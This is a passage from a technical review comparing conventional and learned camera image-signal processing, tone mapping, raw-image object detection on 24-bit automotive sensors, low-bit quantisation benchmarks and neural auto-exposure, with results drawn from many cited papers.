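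5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat a fixed number of times, each time with a different small network. The stage then reverses the transform and passes the image to the classifier.

Step 4 handles the layout of the colour filters, so the learned part does not have to learn it again for each camera. The classifier was MobileNet-v1, a network small enough for phones. Backpropagation adjusted both the classifier and the processing stage to minimise a single loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss did not measure how the intermediate image looked.

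The whole stage adds only about 50,000 parameters to MobileNet's 4.2 million, but it needs about 6,000 operations per pixel, which raises the total computation by more than half.

### Accuracy in dim light

The table shows the percentage of 50,000 simulated test images that each system labelled correctly. The last two columns cover a range of light levels, and a single model had to handle the whole range.

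| Processing | Classifier | 3 lux | 6 lux | 2 to 20 lux | 2 to 200 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware ISP | Trained on clean photographs | 0.2 | 1.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| Hardware ISP | Fine-tuned on the ISP's output | 23.5 | 36.1 | 17.3 | 21.8 |
| Learned denoising ISP, trained separately | Fine-tuned on its output | 29.9 | 36.2 | 14.4 | 20.2 |
| Colour interpolation only | Trained from scratch on noisy images | 23.5 | 32.7 | 35.2 | 42.7 |
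| Joint training | Trained with the processing | 30.5 | 43.6 | 40.9 | 48.5 |

Most of the improvement over the first row came from training the classifier on noisy images. Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy from 0.2%, which is barely better than guessing among 1,000 classes, to 23.5%. Joint training added much less at 3 lux, where it beat the separately trained denoiser by 0.6 points.

The jointly trained system had a far larger lead over the mixed light levels, but the fine-tuned systems did surprisingly poorly there. They scored less than half as well at 2 to 20 lux as at 6 lux, even though images in that range have more light on average. Diamond and colleagues take this as evidence that conventional processing generalises poorly across light levels, but a less suitable training procedure for these systems could produce the same pattern. Joint training gained 6 to 11 points over the classifier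 trained from scratch, which is a safer comparison.

The researchers then tested the models on 1,103 real raw images from a Google Pixel phone. The jointly trained model reached 33.1% accuracy, compared with 27.0% for MobileNet trained from scratch on simulated raw images. Without the Anscombe transform, which equalises the noise, the joint model fell to 28.5%, so the transform contributed most of the gain. The phone's own ISP with an unmodified classifier scored 1.4%, but that classifier had no training on noisy images, and the researchers had fixed the exposure at 1/10,000 of a second, far shorter than a phone would normally choose in dim light.

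### Why the best image for a network can look worse

The joint system's intermediate images were worse than those from standard ISPs by the usual measures of image quality. One such measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends on the average squared difference from the clean original. It therefore gives the same weight to an error in an empty wall as to an equal error in a dog's ear, although a classifier may need only the ear.

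After standard processing, the classifier labelled a dim picture of a Samoyed, a large white dog, as a Maltese, a much smaller breed. The joint system strengthened the contrast of the snout, ears and fur, left more noise in the picture, and labelled it correctly. Diamond and colleagues suggest that the jointly trained processing learns to enhance structures typical of the object and to smooth large plain areas. They base this explanation on inspecting examples. They also point to a step in the hardware ISP that removes colour noise to make pictures look better but destroys fine colour detail.

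The poorer appearance comes from the training goal. When the researchers trained the same processing stage to reproduce clean photographs, it scored slightly higher on image quality than the learned denoising ISP (29.14 dB against 28.88 dB).

Some systems also need a picture for people, such as a car that shows the driver its camera view. *UniISP* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from the carmaker Li Auto, trains one ISP for both purposes. Its loss combines the picture's difference from a pleasing reference with the detection error. A separate connection passes the ISP's internal features directly to the detector. On LOD, a set of 2,230 raw images of eight object classes in dim light, UniISP with the RetinaNet detector reached 63.9% mAP, compared with 61.6% for the Dirty Pixels method and 58.4% for a standard ISP. Without the extra connection, it still reached 62.4%. A picture can therefore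 suit both people and a detector, although training for the detector alone does not produce such a picture.

### The case for keeping the ISP

In *ISP4ML*, Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues (2019) reached a more favourable view of the standard ISP. Most of them worked at Arm, which sells an ISP for driver-assistance cameras. They converted ImageNet photographs into simulated high-dynamic-range raw images by reversing the usual processing steps, simulating three exposures with noise, and merging them. They then passed these images through a software version of a commercial-grade ISP. They trained new networks for each kind of image, raw and processed, so no network was at a disadvantage because raw images were unfamiliar to it.

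The ISP raised the accuracy of four sizes of MobileNet by 4.6 to 12.2 points, averaging 7.0. Small networks gained the most. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 71.0% for ResNet-50 and from 70.1% to 72.3% for the deeper ResNet-101, so larger networks seem better able to learn from raw values.

Tone mapping alone, after the black level was subtracted, added 5.8 points on average. In the simulated raw images, nearly all the pixel values were close to black and a few were very large. To test whether this uneven distribution was the problem, Hansen and colleagues raised every pixel in a set of small photographs to a power between 1 and 10 and retrained a network for each power. A power of 10 turns a mid-range value of 0.5 into about 0.001, but software can reverse the change almost perfectly, so the image loses practically no information. Accuracy still fell by 3.7 points. A network can therefore have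 trouble learning from unevenly distributed values even when they retain the information it needs.

Denoising changed average accuracy by less than 0.3 points and made some networks worse, which agrees with the results of Diamond and colleagues and the earlier finding of Hendrycks and Dietterich on ImageNet-C.

Some of the ISP's advantage may come from using existing training recipes developed for finished photographs. Hansen and colleagues had to change one setting to make training on raw images stable, and they left open whether a different network design would suit raw values better. They also tested their networks on 4,000 real raw images, where the average gain was 5.0 points from the ISP and 3.1 from tone mapping. Accuracy was very low throughout, however. The largest MobileNet labelled 7.7% of the raw images correctly and 15.0% of the processed ones.

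A conventional ISP also needs less computation. Hansen and colleagues estimate that it uses around 1,000 operations per pixel, compared with about a million for some neural replacements. Newer designs have narrowed this gap. *RAW-Adapter* takes 158 milliseconds to process a frame of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, while the 3,000-parameter processor in *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* takes less than 27 milliseconds, which is fast enough for 30 frames per second.

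The strongest argument for an ISP is that it reduces the accuracy lost when the camera changes. Hansen and colleagues trained MobileNet on simulated images from one sensor and tested it on simulated images from another. Without an ISP, accuracy fell from 53.9% to 31.7%. With an ISP tuned to each sensor, it fell by only 4.3 points, which they describe as a 17.5-point advantage.

### How both findings can hold

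*ISP4ML* compares a fixed ISP with no ISP. The main result of *Dirty Pixels* concerns a third option, processing that is trained together with the classifier. That system still demosaics and denoises, so its success doesn't support feeding raw values directly into a standard network.

The two papers do disagree on the narrower choice between a fixed ISP and raw input, probably in large part because their images differed. Hansen and colleagues simulated scenes with a wide range of brightness, where tone mapping matters most. The images in *Dirty Pixels* had an ordinary range and extreme noise, so the denoiser could do more harm. The choice hardly matters in good light. On daytime street scenes from a Nikon camera, Li and colleagues measured an mAP of 89.2% with demosaicing alone, 89.6% with a standard ISP, and 89.7% with the Dirty Pixels method.

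The choice between fixed processing and joint training depends on whether an engineer can train the network for the camera. A network without such training needs familiar input, which an ISP provides by hiding many differences between sensors. But the ISP was not enough in near darkness, as the 0.2% in the first row of the table shows. With training data from the actual camera, joint training can reach higher accuracy than fixed processing.

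### AdaptiveISP: different processing for each image

An intermediate approach leaves the detector unchanged and adapts only the processing. *AdaptiveISP* (2024) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A small network takes the image as input, selects one of ten operations and sets its strength. It then does the same with the result, for up to five steps. The reward for each step is how much it reduces the error of YOLOv3, a standard detector. The reward can also include a penalty for slow operations.

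On LOD, YOLOv3 reached an mAP of 55.6% at an overlap threshold of 0.5 on the camera's processed images, and 71.4% with AdaptiveISP. A fixed sequence of operations, with settings optimised once for the detector, reached 70.1%, so most of the improvement came from tuning the processing to the detector. Choosing steps for each image added little. When the researchers swapped three typical sequences between the groups of images that had received them, mAP changed by one point or less.

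The program usually removed the colour from noisy images in the first step, and it applied tone mapping to scenes with lamps or direct sunlight. It never chose the denoiser, even without a penalty for slowness. But when speed did not count, it applied a combined sharpening and blurring operation to every image, and both blurring and removing colour suppress noise. So the result is evidence against that particular denoiser more than against noise reduction in general.

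The processing also worked with detectors it was not trained with. On LOD, it raised mAP from 57.0% to 69.7% for YOLOX and from 50.3% to 74.0% for DDQ, a detector of a different type. Much of what it learned must be generally useful to networks trained on ordinary photographs.

### Dark-ISP and tone mapping for cars

*Dark-ISP* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) returned to joint training, with a processing stage that resembles a simplified ISP. The first part of this stage multiplies the sensor's four colour values (one red, two green and one blue) by a matrix that combines white balance, averaging of the greens and colour correction. A small network adjusts the matrix both for the whole image and for each pixel. The second part is a learned tone curve, a weighted sum of eight polynomials that leave black and white unchanged. Another network sets the weights at each pixel, so the tone mapping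 is local. An additional loss pulls the output of the first part towards that of the second.

With RetinaNet on LOD, Dark-ISP reached an mAP of 70.4%, compared with 67.3% for a standard ISP and 65.1% for demosaicing alone, all using full-precision raw data. When Guo and colleagues gave the standard ISP images reduced to 8 bits, its score dropped to 59.1%. Keeping the extra bits therefore added about 8 points, and learning the processing added another 3. On NOD, a set of outdoor night images from two cameras, Dark-ISP scored 31.5% on the Sony images and 29.9% on the Nikon images, averaged over several overlap thresholds. These scores were 2.5 to 3.2 points higher than the standard ISP's.

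In *RAWild*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) retested several methods, training them all with one common procedure, and got a different ranking. The table shows mAP in per cent at an overlap of one half. The detector uses a ResNet-50 in the first three columns and a Swin Transformer, a newer type of network, in the last.

| Processing | Street scenes, artificially darkened | AODRaw (varied weather and light) | LOD | LOD, Swin Transformer |
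|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear raw) | 76.7 | 23.0 | 57.1 | 52.8 |
| Standard ISP | 83.9 | 32.4 | 58.8 | 69.8 |
| AdaptiveISP | 88.7 | 33.8 | 61.4 | 59.9 |
| Dark-ISP | 71.4 | 32.4 | 55.6 | 63.0 |
| RAWild | 89.1 | 36.2 | 69.1 | 69.9 |

Dark-ISP did no better than the standard ISP in any of these columns, and with ResNet-50 it also scored slightly lower on a set of 24-bit driving images. Liu and colleagues were promoting their own method and may not have found the best settings for its rivals. Their results for the standard ISP are still hard to dismiss, because it beat linear raw input everywhere and, with the Swin Transformer on LOD, came within 0.1 points of their own method. A three-point gain from learned processing in one paper may therefore disappear with another detector or training procedure.

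*Deep Learning Tone-Mapping and Demosaicing for Automotive Vision Systems* (Stojkovic, Aelterman and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on tone mapping, the step that mattered most in *ISP4ML*. It presents two networks that convert images with 12 or 16 bits per colour into the 8-bit images that most detectors use. The first tone-maps a full-colour image and suppresses its noise. The second starts from the raw image and also demosaics it. Both are designed to make road users easier to detect while keeping the picture realistic. On difficult traffic scenes, they gave better detection and image quality than standard-dynamic-range images and existing tone-mapping methods. Because the output has 8 bits, a carmaker could add such a network without replacing its detector. The choice of exposure still matters because the networks cannot recover clipped detail.

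### Moving learned processing to another sensor

Guo and colleagues trained and tested Dark-ISP separately on Sony and Nikon images, so their results do not show whether learned processing transfers between cameras. Li and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the same two cameras. On Nikon images, UniISP scored 38.4% when trained on Nikon images and 32.1% when trained only on Sony images. A detector trained on ordinary finished Nikon pictures scored 34.5%. The loss from changing cameras was therefore larger than the gain from learned processing. Li and colleagues call the transfer reasonable, and UniISP transferred far better than the raw-trained network in *ISP4ML*. They did not test a standard ISP with a Sony-trained detector, so some of the loss may come from differences between the two sets of scenes.

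AdaptiveISP transferred more smoothly to a new camera. After training on Canon images from LOD, it reached an mAP of 70.1% on 141 street images from a OnePlus phone, compared with 69.8% for the fixed sequence tuned on LOD. A method that adapts only the settings did slightly better, at 70.9%. AdaptiveISP has an easier task here than UniISP because conventional processing first converts the raw data to linear colour, and the detector had already been trained on ordinary photographs. The test did not include a version trained on the phone's own images, so it does not show how much the change of camera reduced accuracy.

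Although the joint model in *Dirty Pixels* was trained on simulated Nexus 5 noise, it still outperformed the other methods on real images from the Pixel. Its image-processing stage takes the noise level as an input, so it does not have to assume that every camera is equally noisy.

Another option is to train on several sensors at once. Liu and colleagues found that a detector trained on linear raw images lost accuracy sharply when they changed the exposure, the colour of the light or the bit depth. RAWild therefore uses the distribution of pixel values in each image to set a tone curve and local colour corrections. On a mixed set from four cameras, with 10 to 24 bits per value, it reached an mAP of 35.3%, compared with 26.0% for Dark-ISP, 25.4% for linear raw and 23.3% for *RAW-Adapter*. Liu and colleagues did not include a standard ISP in this comparison, although *ISP4ML* found that the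 main advantage of a standard ISP is that it hides differences between sensors.

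## Detecting road users in 24-bit raw images

Most of the raw images used to test learned processing had between 10 and 14 bits per value. Sensors made for driving can deliver 24 bits, and the extra range creates additional difficulties for a detector. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied these difficulties in *Toward RAW Object Detection* with a new dataset, ROD, which some later papers call RAOD. It contains 25,207 road scenes from day and night driving, with 237,379 labelled cars, trucks, trams, tricycles, cyclists and pedestrians. The public release has about 20,000 labelled images, and roughly three quarters of its training images show night scenes.

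The camera had a Sony IMX490 sensor, which divides each pixel into two sub-pixels and reads each at two exposure times. A weighted sum combines the four 12-bit readings into one 24-bit value. Because a 12-bit reading has only 4,096 levels, the values for the brightest light must rise in coarse steps. The file covers a very wide range of brightness, but the sensor doesn't measure any pixel to one part in 16.8 million, the precision 24 bits could represent.

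### Fitting 24 bits into 8

A 24-bit value runs from 0 to 16,777,215. Reducing it linearly to 8 bits means dividing by 65,536 and rounding down, so every value below 65,536 becomes zero. This removes the lowest 16 of the 24 doublings of light the format can express, and the top eight, or 48 dB, share the remaining 255 levels.

A logarithm instead assigns levels by ratio. It divides 255 steps equally among the 24 doublings, so each doubling covers between 10 and 11 levels, and neighbouring levels differ in brightness by about 7% throughout the scale. A gamma curve lies between the two, depending on the power. The table shows the 8-bit level that each method gives to five values.

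| 24-bit value | Linear | Power of 1/2.2 | Power of 0.09 | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 86 | 70 |
| 1,700 | 0 | 3 | 111 | 114 |
| 60,000 | 0 | 19 | 153 | 168 |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | 70 | 197 | 211 |
| 16,777,215 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |

The value 1,700 again represents the pedestrian in a scene with headlights. The power of 1/2.2 that suits ordinary photographs maps this value to level 3, where a jacket and trousers of different brightness would be hard to separate. The logarithm places a jacket twice as bright as the trousers 10 or 11 levels above them.

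The logarithm gives the darkest doublings as many levels as the brightest, even if the darkest contain only noise. A 24-bit file can hold a range of 144 dB. If a sensor recorded only 120 dB, the lowest four doublings would hold no usable signal but would still take up about 42 of the 255 levels.

### Why a detector does badly on the raw values

When a detector receives the 24-bit values directly, software usually scales them to fractions between 0 and 1. The pedestrian's values are then about 0.0001, but rounding doesn't erase the detail. Even so, the detectors that Xu and colleagues trained on such values performed poorly. They used the smallest version of YOLOX, a fast detector, with only 0.9 million parameters. By day, it reached an mAP of 34.6% on raw values and 52.1% on the output of a commercial automotive ISP. At night, the figures were 1.7% and 50.3%. Each detector was trained from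 scratch on the same kind of image it was tested on, so unfamiliar input can't explain the difference.

Applying only a gamma curve to the daytime raw images raised mAP from 32.3% to 51.7%. A complete software ISP, which also demosaiced, white-balanced, denoised and compressed the images, reached 53.3%, but only 35.2% without the gamma curve. Hansen and colleagues likewise found that tone mapping provides most of an ISP's benefit for recognition.

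Xu and colleagues suggest that the network has trouble extracting texture because nearly all the values are close to zero. A few bright lamps, with values near 1, then dominate the corrections that training makes to the network. For example, if the road behind the pedestrian has a value of 1,200, the edge between them is a step of 0.00003 on the scale from 0 to 1, while the step at the edge of a headlight is more than 30,000 times as large.

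Li, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Visual Computing with Camera RAW Snapshots*, tried to derive the effect mathematically. They approximated the distribution of brightness over an image's patches by

p(μ) = kμ² − kμ + k/6 + 1

where μ is the mean brightness of a patch, from 0 to 1. A positive k describes an image with many very dark and very bright patches, and a negative k one with mostly middle tones, like a finished photograph. The variance of μ is then 1/12 + k/180. In their approximation, the random variation in the training corrections grows with this variance, so a larger k makes training slower and less stable.

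The derivation offers a plausible mechanism but fits ROD poorly. The formula fixes the mean brightness at 0.5, while most pixels in a 24-bit road scene are nearly black. It also becomes negative for some brightness values unless k is between −6 and 12, which limits the variance to between 0.05 and 0.15. This threefold difference in variance seems too small to explain why a detector finds almost nothing at night.

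Raw input lowered detection scores much less at lower bit depths. Xu and colleagues measured a drop of 0.5 points on 10-bit phone images and 2.0 points on 12-bit images from a Nikon camera, compared with 17.5 points on ROD's daytime images. The three datasets also differ in cameras and scenes, so bit depth may not be the only cause. On ROD, a YOLOX with ten times as many parameters still dropped 22 points, while Sparse R-CNN, a different type of detector with 105 million parameters, dropped only 7.

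### An adjustable tone curve

To avoid a hand-chosen curve, Xu and colleagues placed a small adjustment module in front of the detector:

1. The module shrinks the image to 256 by 256 pixels, and two small networks examine this copy.
2. One network chooses an exponent γ for the whole image, and the module raises every pixel of the full-size image to that power.
3. The other network divides the brightness scale into equal pieces and chooses, for each part of the image, how strongly to amplify each piece.
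4. The module averages the two results, and a few convolutional layers turn the average into the detector's input.

Nearly all pixels in a 24-bit image fall into the lowest piece of the scale, so step 3 probably acts mainly as a local brightness control. The module has about 80,000 parameters. As in *Dirty Pixels*, it is trained together with the detector, using only the detection error.

In *Beyond RGB*, Gamrian, Barel and colleagues (2025) at Sony, which makes the sensor, repeated the comparison on the public images. They used Faster R-CNN, an older and larger detector, and reduced the images to a height of 400 pixels. They also proposed a module that applies a gamma curve, a brightness shift, a colour correction and white balance to separate copies of the raw image, then merges the results. The table shows mAP in per cent, averaged over several overlap thresholds.

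| Input | Xu, day | Xu, night | Gamrian, day | Gamrian, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 34.6 | 1.7 | 21.4 | 30.4 |
| ISP | 52.1 | 50.3 | 24.5 | 38.9 |
| Logarithm | 51.5 | 49.8 | 23.8 | 39.5 |
| One gamma curve for all images | 52.1 | 50.8 | 24.5 | 39.6 |
| Module by Xu and colleagues | 58.7 | 54.2 | 26.2 | 40.6 |
| Module by Gamrian and colleagues | – | – | 28.3 | 44.5 |

The methods rank similarly in both papers, but the gaps between them differ greatly. Raw input at night lowered the score by 49 points in the first test and 8.5 in the second. The near-total failure in the first test therefore depends on the detector or its training, and 24-bit values don't make it unavoidable. Gamrian and colleagues also tried a network with about twice as many parameters on the raw night images. It reached 34.7%, still below the smaller network's score on processed night images.

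The advantage of the module by Xu and colleagues over an ISP fell from 6.6 to 1.7 points by day and from 3.9 to 1.7 at night. The Sony team also used free software as its ISP, whereas Xu and colleagues had used an automotive chip. In both tests, a fixed gamma curve did about as well as the ISP. Some tone mapping is clearly necessary, but how much more a learned version helps depends on the set-up.

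### What a logarithm does to changes in light

Software can compute the logarithm of any linear image. The difference between neighbouring pixels then stays the same when the light on both changes by the same factor, as it does with a logarithmic sensor but not with a gamma curve.

Maxwell, Singhania and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Lenses*, tested whether this property helps classification. About a hundred people took roughly 10,000 raw photographs of ten kinds of object, including apples, mugs and stop signs. The researchers made three versions of each photograph and trained separate networks on them from scratch. They then randomly changed the brightness and colour balance of the test images. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

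| Network and test images | Ordinary 8-bit | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unchanged | 86.9 | 88.9 | 90.6 |
| ResNet-18, brightness and colour changed | 67.3 | 71.9 | 83.9 |
| DenseNet-121, unchanged | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.9 |
| DenseNet-121, brightness and colour changed | 81.0 | 82.0 | 86.9 |

The logarithm helped little on unchanged images, especially with DenseNet-121, but it greatly reduced the loss of accuracy when the light changed. Training on varied images can provide much of the same protection. In a test with a small third network, accuracy under both changes was 54.7% for ordinary images and 56.2% for logarithmic ones. Including such changes in the training images raised accuracy to 73.5% and 76.4%, respectively.

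The benefit doesn't seem to come from extra bits. Maxwell and colleagues also took the 8-bit JPEG versions, reversed their gamma encoding and computed the logarithm. ResNet-18 trained and tested on these images reached 89.9%, close to the result for true raw data. However, their images were well exposed, and none had the dynamic range of a night road. Changing the brightness in software also leaves out the extra noise of a dim scene, which the logarithm would make more visible.

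### RAWDet-7: raw images at 4, 6 and 8 bits

If a good tone curve matters more than the number of bits, a camera might save power and memory by recording far fewer bits. *RAWDet-7* (Fatima, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a benchmark of 24,864 training and 7,688 test images. The benchmark combines ROD with three older collections: 10-bit daytime images from a phone, 12-bit daytime images from a Nikon camera, and 14-bit night images from a Nikon and a Sony camera. The images come from five sensors, though most are from ROD. The labels cover cars, trucks, trams, buses, people, bicycles and motorcycles.

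The researchers reduced each raw value X from its original N bits to n bits in several ways. With x = X / (2ᴺ − 1), which puts the value on a scale from 0 to 1, the formulas are

linear: q = floor(x × (2ⁿ − 1))

logarithmic: q = floor((L − Lmin) / (Lmax − Lmin) × (2ⁿ − 1)), where L = log(X + 1)

learned gamma: q = floor(x^γ × (2ⁿ − 1))

Here Lmin and Lmax are the smallest and largest values of L. A fourth version applies an exponent γ after the logarithm, and γ is learned together with the detector. Because a tiny change in γ usually leaves the rounded values the same, training computes gradients as if there were no rounding.

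Four bits give only 16 levels. Linearly scaling a 24-bit image to 4 bits turns every value below about 1.1 million into zero, which would include most of a night scene. With logarithmic scaling over the full range, neighbouring levels differ in brightness by a factor of about 3. The steps are finer if the image spans a smaller range.

Fatima and colleagues trained three detectors, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and PAA, on each kind of image. With linear scaling, all three did worst at 4 bits. With a logarithm or a learned gamma, they did about as well on 4-bit raw images as on 8-bit processed ones. The fixed logarithm did at least as well as the learned gamma. Using separate exponents for day and night, or for each of the five sensors, made little difference. The same group had already reported in *γ-Quant* (2025) that 4-bit raw images with learned scaling could match 12-bit ones.

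The fourth detector was MM-Grounding-DINO, a foundation model, which is a large network trained on broad data, here ordinary photographs with text. The researchers froze the detector and trained either nothing or only the exponent γ. The table shows its average precision in per cent at an overlap of one half. On the processed 8-bit images, it scored 21.5%.

| Bits | Linear | Logarithm | Learned gamma | Logarithm and learned gamma |
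|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0 | 13.8 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| 6 | 8.1 | 18.2 | 20.6 | 23.0 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 18.6 | 20.7 | 23.3 |
| 12 | 9.2 | 18.7 | 19.6 | 23.2 |

Four bits are not enough for a frozen model. The best 4-bit version was about 5 points below the processed images, and 4-bit images match the processed ones only when the detector is trained on 4-bit images. At 6 bits, the combined curve did slightly better than the processed images, and more bits added almost nothing. The comparison favours the learned curves a little, because the researchers tuned them for the model but used the processed images as they were.

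The processed images from ROD were also a weak baseline. ROD's public release has no processed images, so Fatima and colleagues made their own by balancing the colours and raising the values to a power of 0.09, which they found by trial and error. This curve is close to a logarithm (see the table of 8-bit levels), so for most of the benchmark, comparing raw with processed images means comparing two similar tone curves. The benchmark shows that a detector can work with very few levels, but it is weak evidence that a carmaker could do without a well-tuned ISP. The researchers also produced the low-bit images in software from high-bit recordings, so the images lack the errors that a real 4-bit converter would add.

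### Labels drawn on processed images

Fatima and colleagues found missing objects and mistakes in the labels of the older collections, such as a motorcycle marked as a person, and replaced the labels. They used a commercial detector, Grounding DINO 1.5, to draw new boxes on the processed versions of the images and kept only the boxes with a confidence of at least 0.8. In a survey, 53 people each compared the new and old labels for 25 images and preferred the new ones in 76% of cases.

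This procedure biases the benchmark against raw input. If processing has hidden a cyclist in a shadow, the cyclist gets no label, and detecting them in the raw image counts as a false positive. The benchmark therefore can't measure the main advantage that raw images might have. It also favours objects that are easy to detect with a network trained on photographs. The frozen MM-Grounding-DINO belongs to the same family as the detector that produced the labels, so the two may miss the same objects.

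A second task in the benchmark has a similar bias. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described marked objects in 500 images, and a smaller Gemini model compared these descriptions with descriptions of the full-resolution processed pictures. The descriptions matched more closely when the images used the combined curve than when they were scaled linearly, but no raw version could score higher for showing a detail that the processed picture lacked.

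Human labelling on several exposures, or with a second sensor such as a laser scanner, would give a fairer test, but neither would be cheap for tens of thousands of images. The automatic labels alone cost about 3,400 in API fees, and Fatima and colleagues say the cost of labelling is an obstacle to adding more sensors.

### Training on several sensors

Detectors trained on all of RAWDet-7 generally did better on each collection than detectors trained only on that collection. The gain was clearest for the Sony and Nikon night images. It appeared with learned gamma and with processed images, but PAA did not benefit on linearly scaled images. A suitable tone curve seems to make images from different sensors similar enough for a detector to learn from all of them.

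These results don't show how a detector would perform on a new camera, because every sensor in the test images also supplied training images. Training on all but one sensor and testing on the one left out would show this, at least for five cameras. Some of the gain may also come from having more examples, since the combined set is several times larger than any of its parts except ROD.

### A tunnel exit

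In the paper where they analysed the brightness distribution, Li and colleagues also introduced ρ-Vision, a system that detects objects in raw images without an ISP. They recorded road scenes with five cameras, including a 24-bit camera made for driving. They used the 24-bit camera for tests at tunnel exits, where the dark wall and the daylight outside appear in the same frame.

They trained one YOLOv8 detector on the raw images and another on images from the ISP of a commercial vision chip. The mAP was 63.3% for raw images and 56.8% for processed ones. Using raw images raised average precision from 27.9% to 35.5% for traffic lights and from 61.2% to 69.7% for traffic signs. Without the ISP, the whole process took about 18 milliseconds per image instead of 66.

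However, the 24-bit camera supplied only 261 images. If the researchers set aside 30% for testing, as they did with their other cameras, the result comes from fewer than 80 test images. A random split could also put neighbouring frames from the same tunnel into both the training and test sets.

The choice of ISP may also explain part of the gain. In another experiment, Li and colleagues processed the same iPhone raw images with the phone's own ISP and with the chip's. A detector trained and tested on the phone's output reached an mAP of 54.6%, the same as a detector for raw images. With the chip's ISP, which experts had tuned, the mAP was 52.9%. A better ISP might therefore have narrowed the gap at the tunnel exit.

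The experiment also shows how sensitive a detector is to a change in image processing. The detector trained on the phone's pictures scored only 17.3% on test images processed by the chip's ISP with its default settings. Tuning the ISP raised the score to 39.7%. The scenes, lens and sensor were the same throughout, so the processing alone caused a loss of 15 to 37 points. A detector that takes raw input avoids this risk but still has to cope with differences between sensors.

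The benefit of raw input varied across the other cameras. On two phones with 12-bit raw images, raw values with a gamma curve scored within 0.6 points of the phones' processed images. On a 14-bit industrial camera, raw values with the curve reached 64.2%, compared with 58.3% for processed images and 43.8% for raw values without the curve. In night scenes, mAP for small objects rose from 17.0% to 28.2%. Phone makers tune their ISPs carefully, so the industrial camera's larger gain may reflect weaker processing as much as its two extra bits.

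### Detectors designed for photographs

The comparisons also put raw input at a disadvantage because engineers developed the detectors and their training settings on ordinary images. Maxwell and colleagues needed a different optimiser and learning rate for logarithmic data, and rescaling it to the usual range from 0 to 1 made training worse. In RAWDet-7, all three trained detectors started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Its earliest layers, whose filters respond most directly to pixel values, stayed frozen.

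*Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions* (2025) reports that pretraining on ordinary photographs limits a detector's performance on raw images. The study used 7,785 raw images covering 62 object classes and nine kinds of light and weather. After pretraining on raw images simulated from ImageNet, the raw detector reached an mAP of 34.8%, compared with 34.0% for one that used processed images. The 0.8-point advantage is small, but the raw detector didn't need an image signal processor (ISP).

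Simulated raw images can also provide labelled training data for detection. Li and colleagues trained a network to convert ordinary driving photographs into raw images resembling those from an iPhone, without matched pairs of the two. The original labels still applied to the converted images. A detector trained on these images found cars in real iPhone raw images with an average precision of 59.1%. A detector trained on the original photographs reached 55.6% on the phone's processed pictures and 51.1% on its raw images. *ReRAW*, from Sony's AI laboratory, similarly reports that small detectors first trained on a mixture of simulated and real raw images outperform both detectors using conventionally processed images and detectors adapted from photographs.

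Simulation is least convincing for 24-bit scenes, because a converter can reverse a photograph's tone curve but not its saturation.

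## Choosing and combining exposures for an object detector

An engineer can use an ordinary sensor and set its exposure for the part of the scene that the detector needs, instead of recording the whole scene in 24 bits. This is hardest at a tunnel exit or against a low sun. *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Mannan and Heide, 2021) puts the dynamic range of a typical outdoor scene at about 120 dB, far more than an ordinary sensor can record in one capture.

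Suppose the sunlit road beyond a tunnel exit is 1,000 times as bright as a car still inside. On a sensor with a full well of 10,000 electrons and a read noise of 2 electrons, an exposure that collects 8,000 electrons from the road collects only 8 from the car, giving the car a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2.3. An exposure 16 times as long raises that ratio to about 11, but the road and everything on it saturate.

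The camera also has to set each exposure before taking the picture. Lens, the method tested on ImageNet-ES, avoids this by photographing the same scene at many settings, which isn't possible from a moving car.

### How neural auto-exposure works

Onzon and colleagues replaced the usual mean-brightness rule with a small network, which they trained together with the detector. The network takes two kinds of input from the current frame.

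The first input is a set of 59 histograms that count the green pixels at each of 256 brightness levels. One histogram covers the whole frame, nine cover the cells of a 3 by 3 grid, and 49 cover those of a 7 by 7 grid. Together they show where the dark and bright areas lie, which a single average would not. The second input carries some information about what the frame contains. It comes from an early layer of the detector, which has to process the frame anyway.

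From these inputs the network computes a number s between 0 and 1, and the software converts it into a factor for the exposure:

u = 10^(2s − 1)

A value of 0.5 leaves the exposure unchanged, and the extremes divide or multiply it by 10. To reach the new exposure, the camera first lengthens the exposure time, up to 15 milliseconds, and then raises the gain.

In use, the software smooths the predictions by applying only the tenth root of u to each new frame, so a predicted tenfold change alters the next exposure by 26%. Even if the network predicted the right correction every time, an exposure that started off by a factor of ten would still be off by about 25% after 22 frames. At the system's 30 frames per second, that is 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 16 metres.

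### Training without a camera in the loop

Training such a network requires recordings that contain the image a different exposure would have produced. High dynamic range (HDR) recordings contain it, at least approximately, but ordinary ones don't. Onzon and colleagues recorded 500 five-frame driving sequences with a Sony IMX490, the same sensor model as in ROD. About half showed daytime scenes, 20% dusk and 30% night. From 400 of the sequences they made 1,600 pairs of successive frames for training, and from the other 100 they made 400 pairs for testing. Human annotators labelled cars, large vehicles, bikes, people, traffic lights and traffic signs.

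Each training step uses one pair:

1. The software computes the exposure that would put the first frame's mean at half the maximum value, then multiplies it by a random factor between 0.1 and 10 to make it wrong.
2. It simulates a 12-bit capture of the first frame at that exposure. It converts brightness to electrons, adds noise, applies the gain, rounds, and clips at 4,095.
3. The exposure network computes its correction from this capture.
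4. The software simulates the second frame at the corrected exposure.
5. A trainable ISP processes the second frame, and Faster R-CNN, the detector, searches it for objects.
6. Training adjusts the exposure network, the ISP and the detector together to reduce the error on the second frame.

The training error is the usual Faster R-CNN loss. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then assigns each region a class and refines its box. The loss penalizes wrong classifications and misplaced boxes in both stages. The only term Onzon and colleagues added is a small penalty on large weights in the exposure network. Nobody has to label correct exposures, and the correct exposure depends on the detector, which changes together with the exposure network during training.

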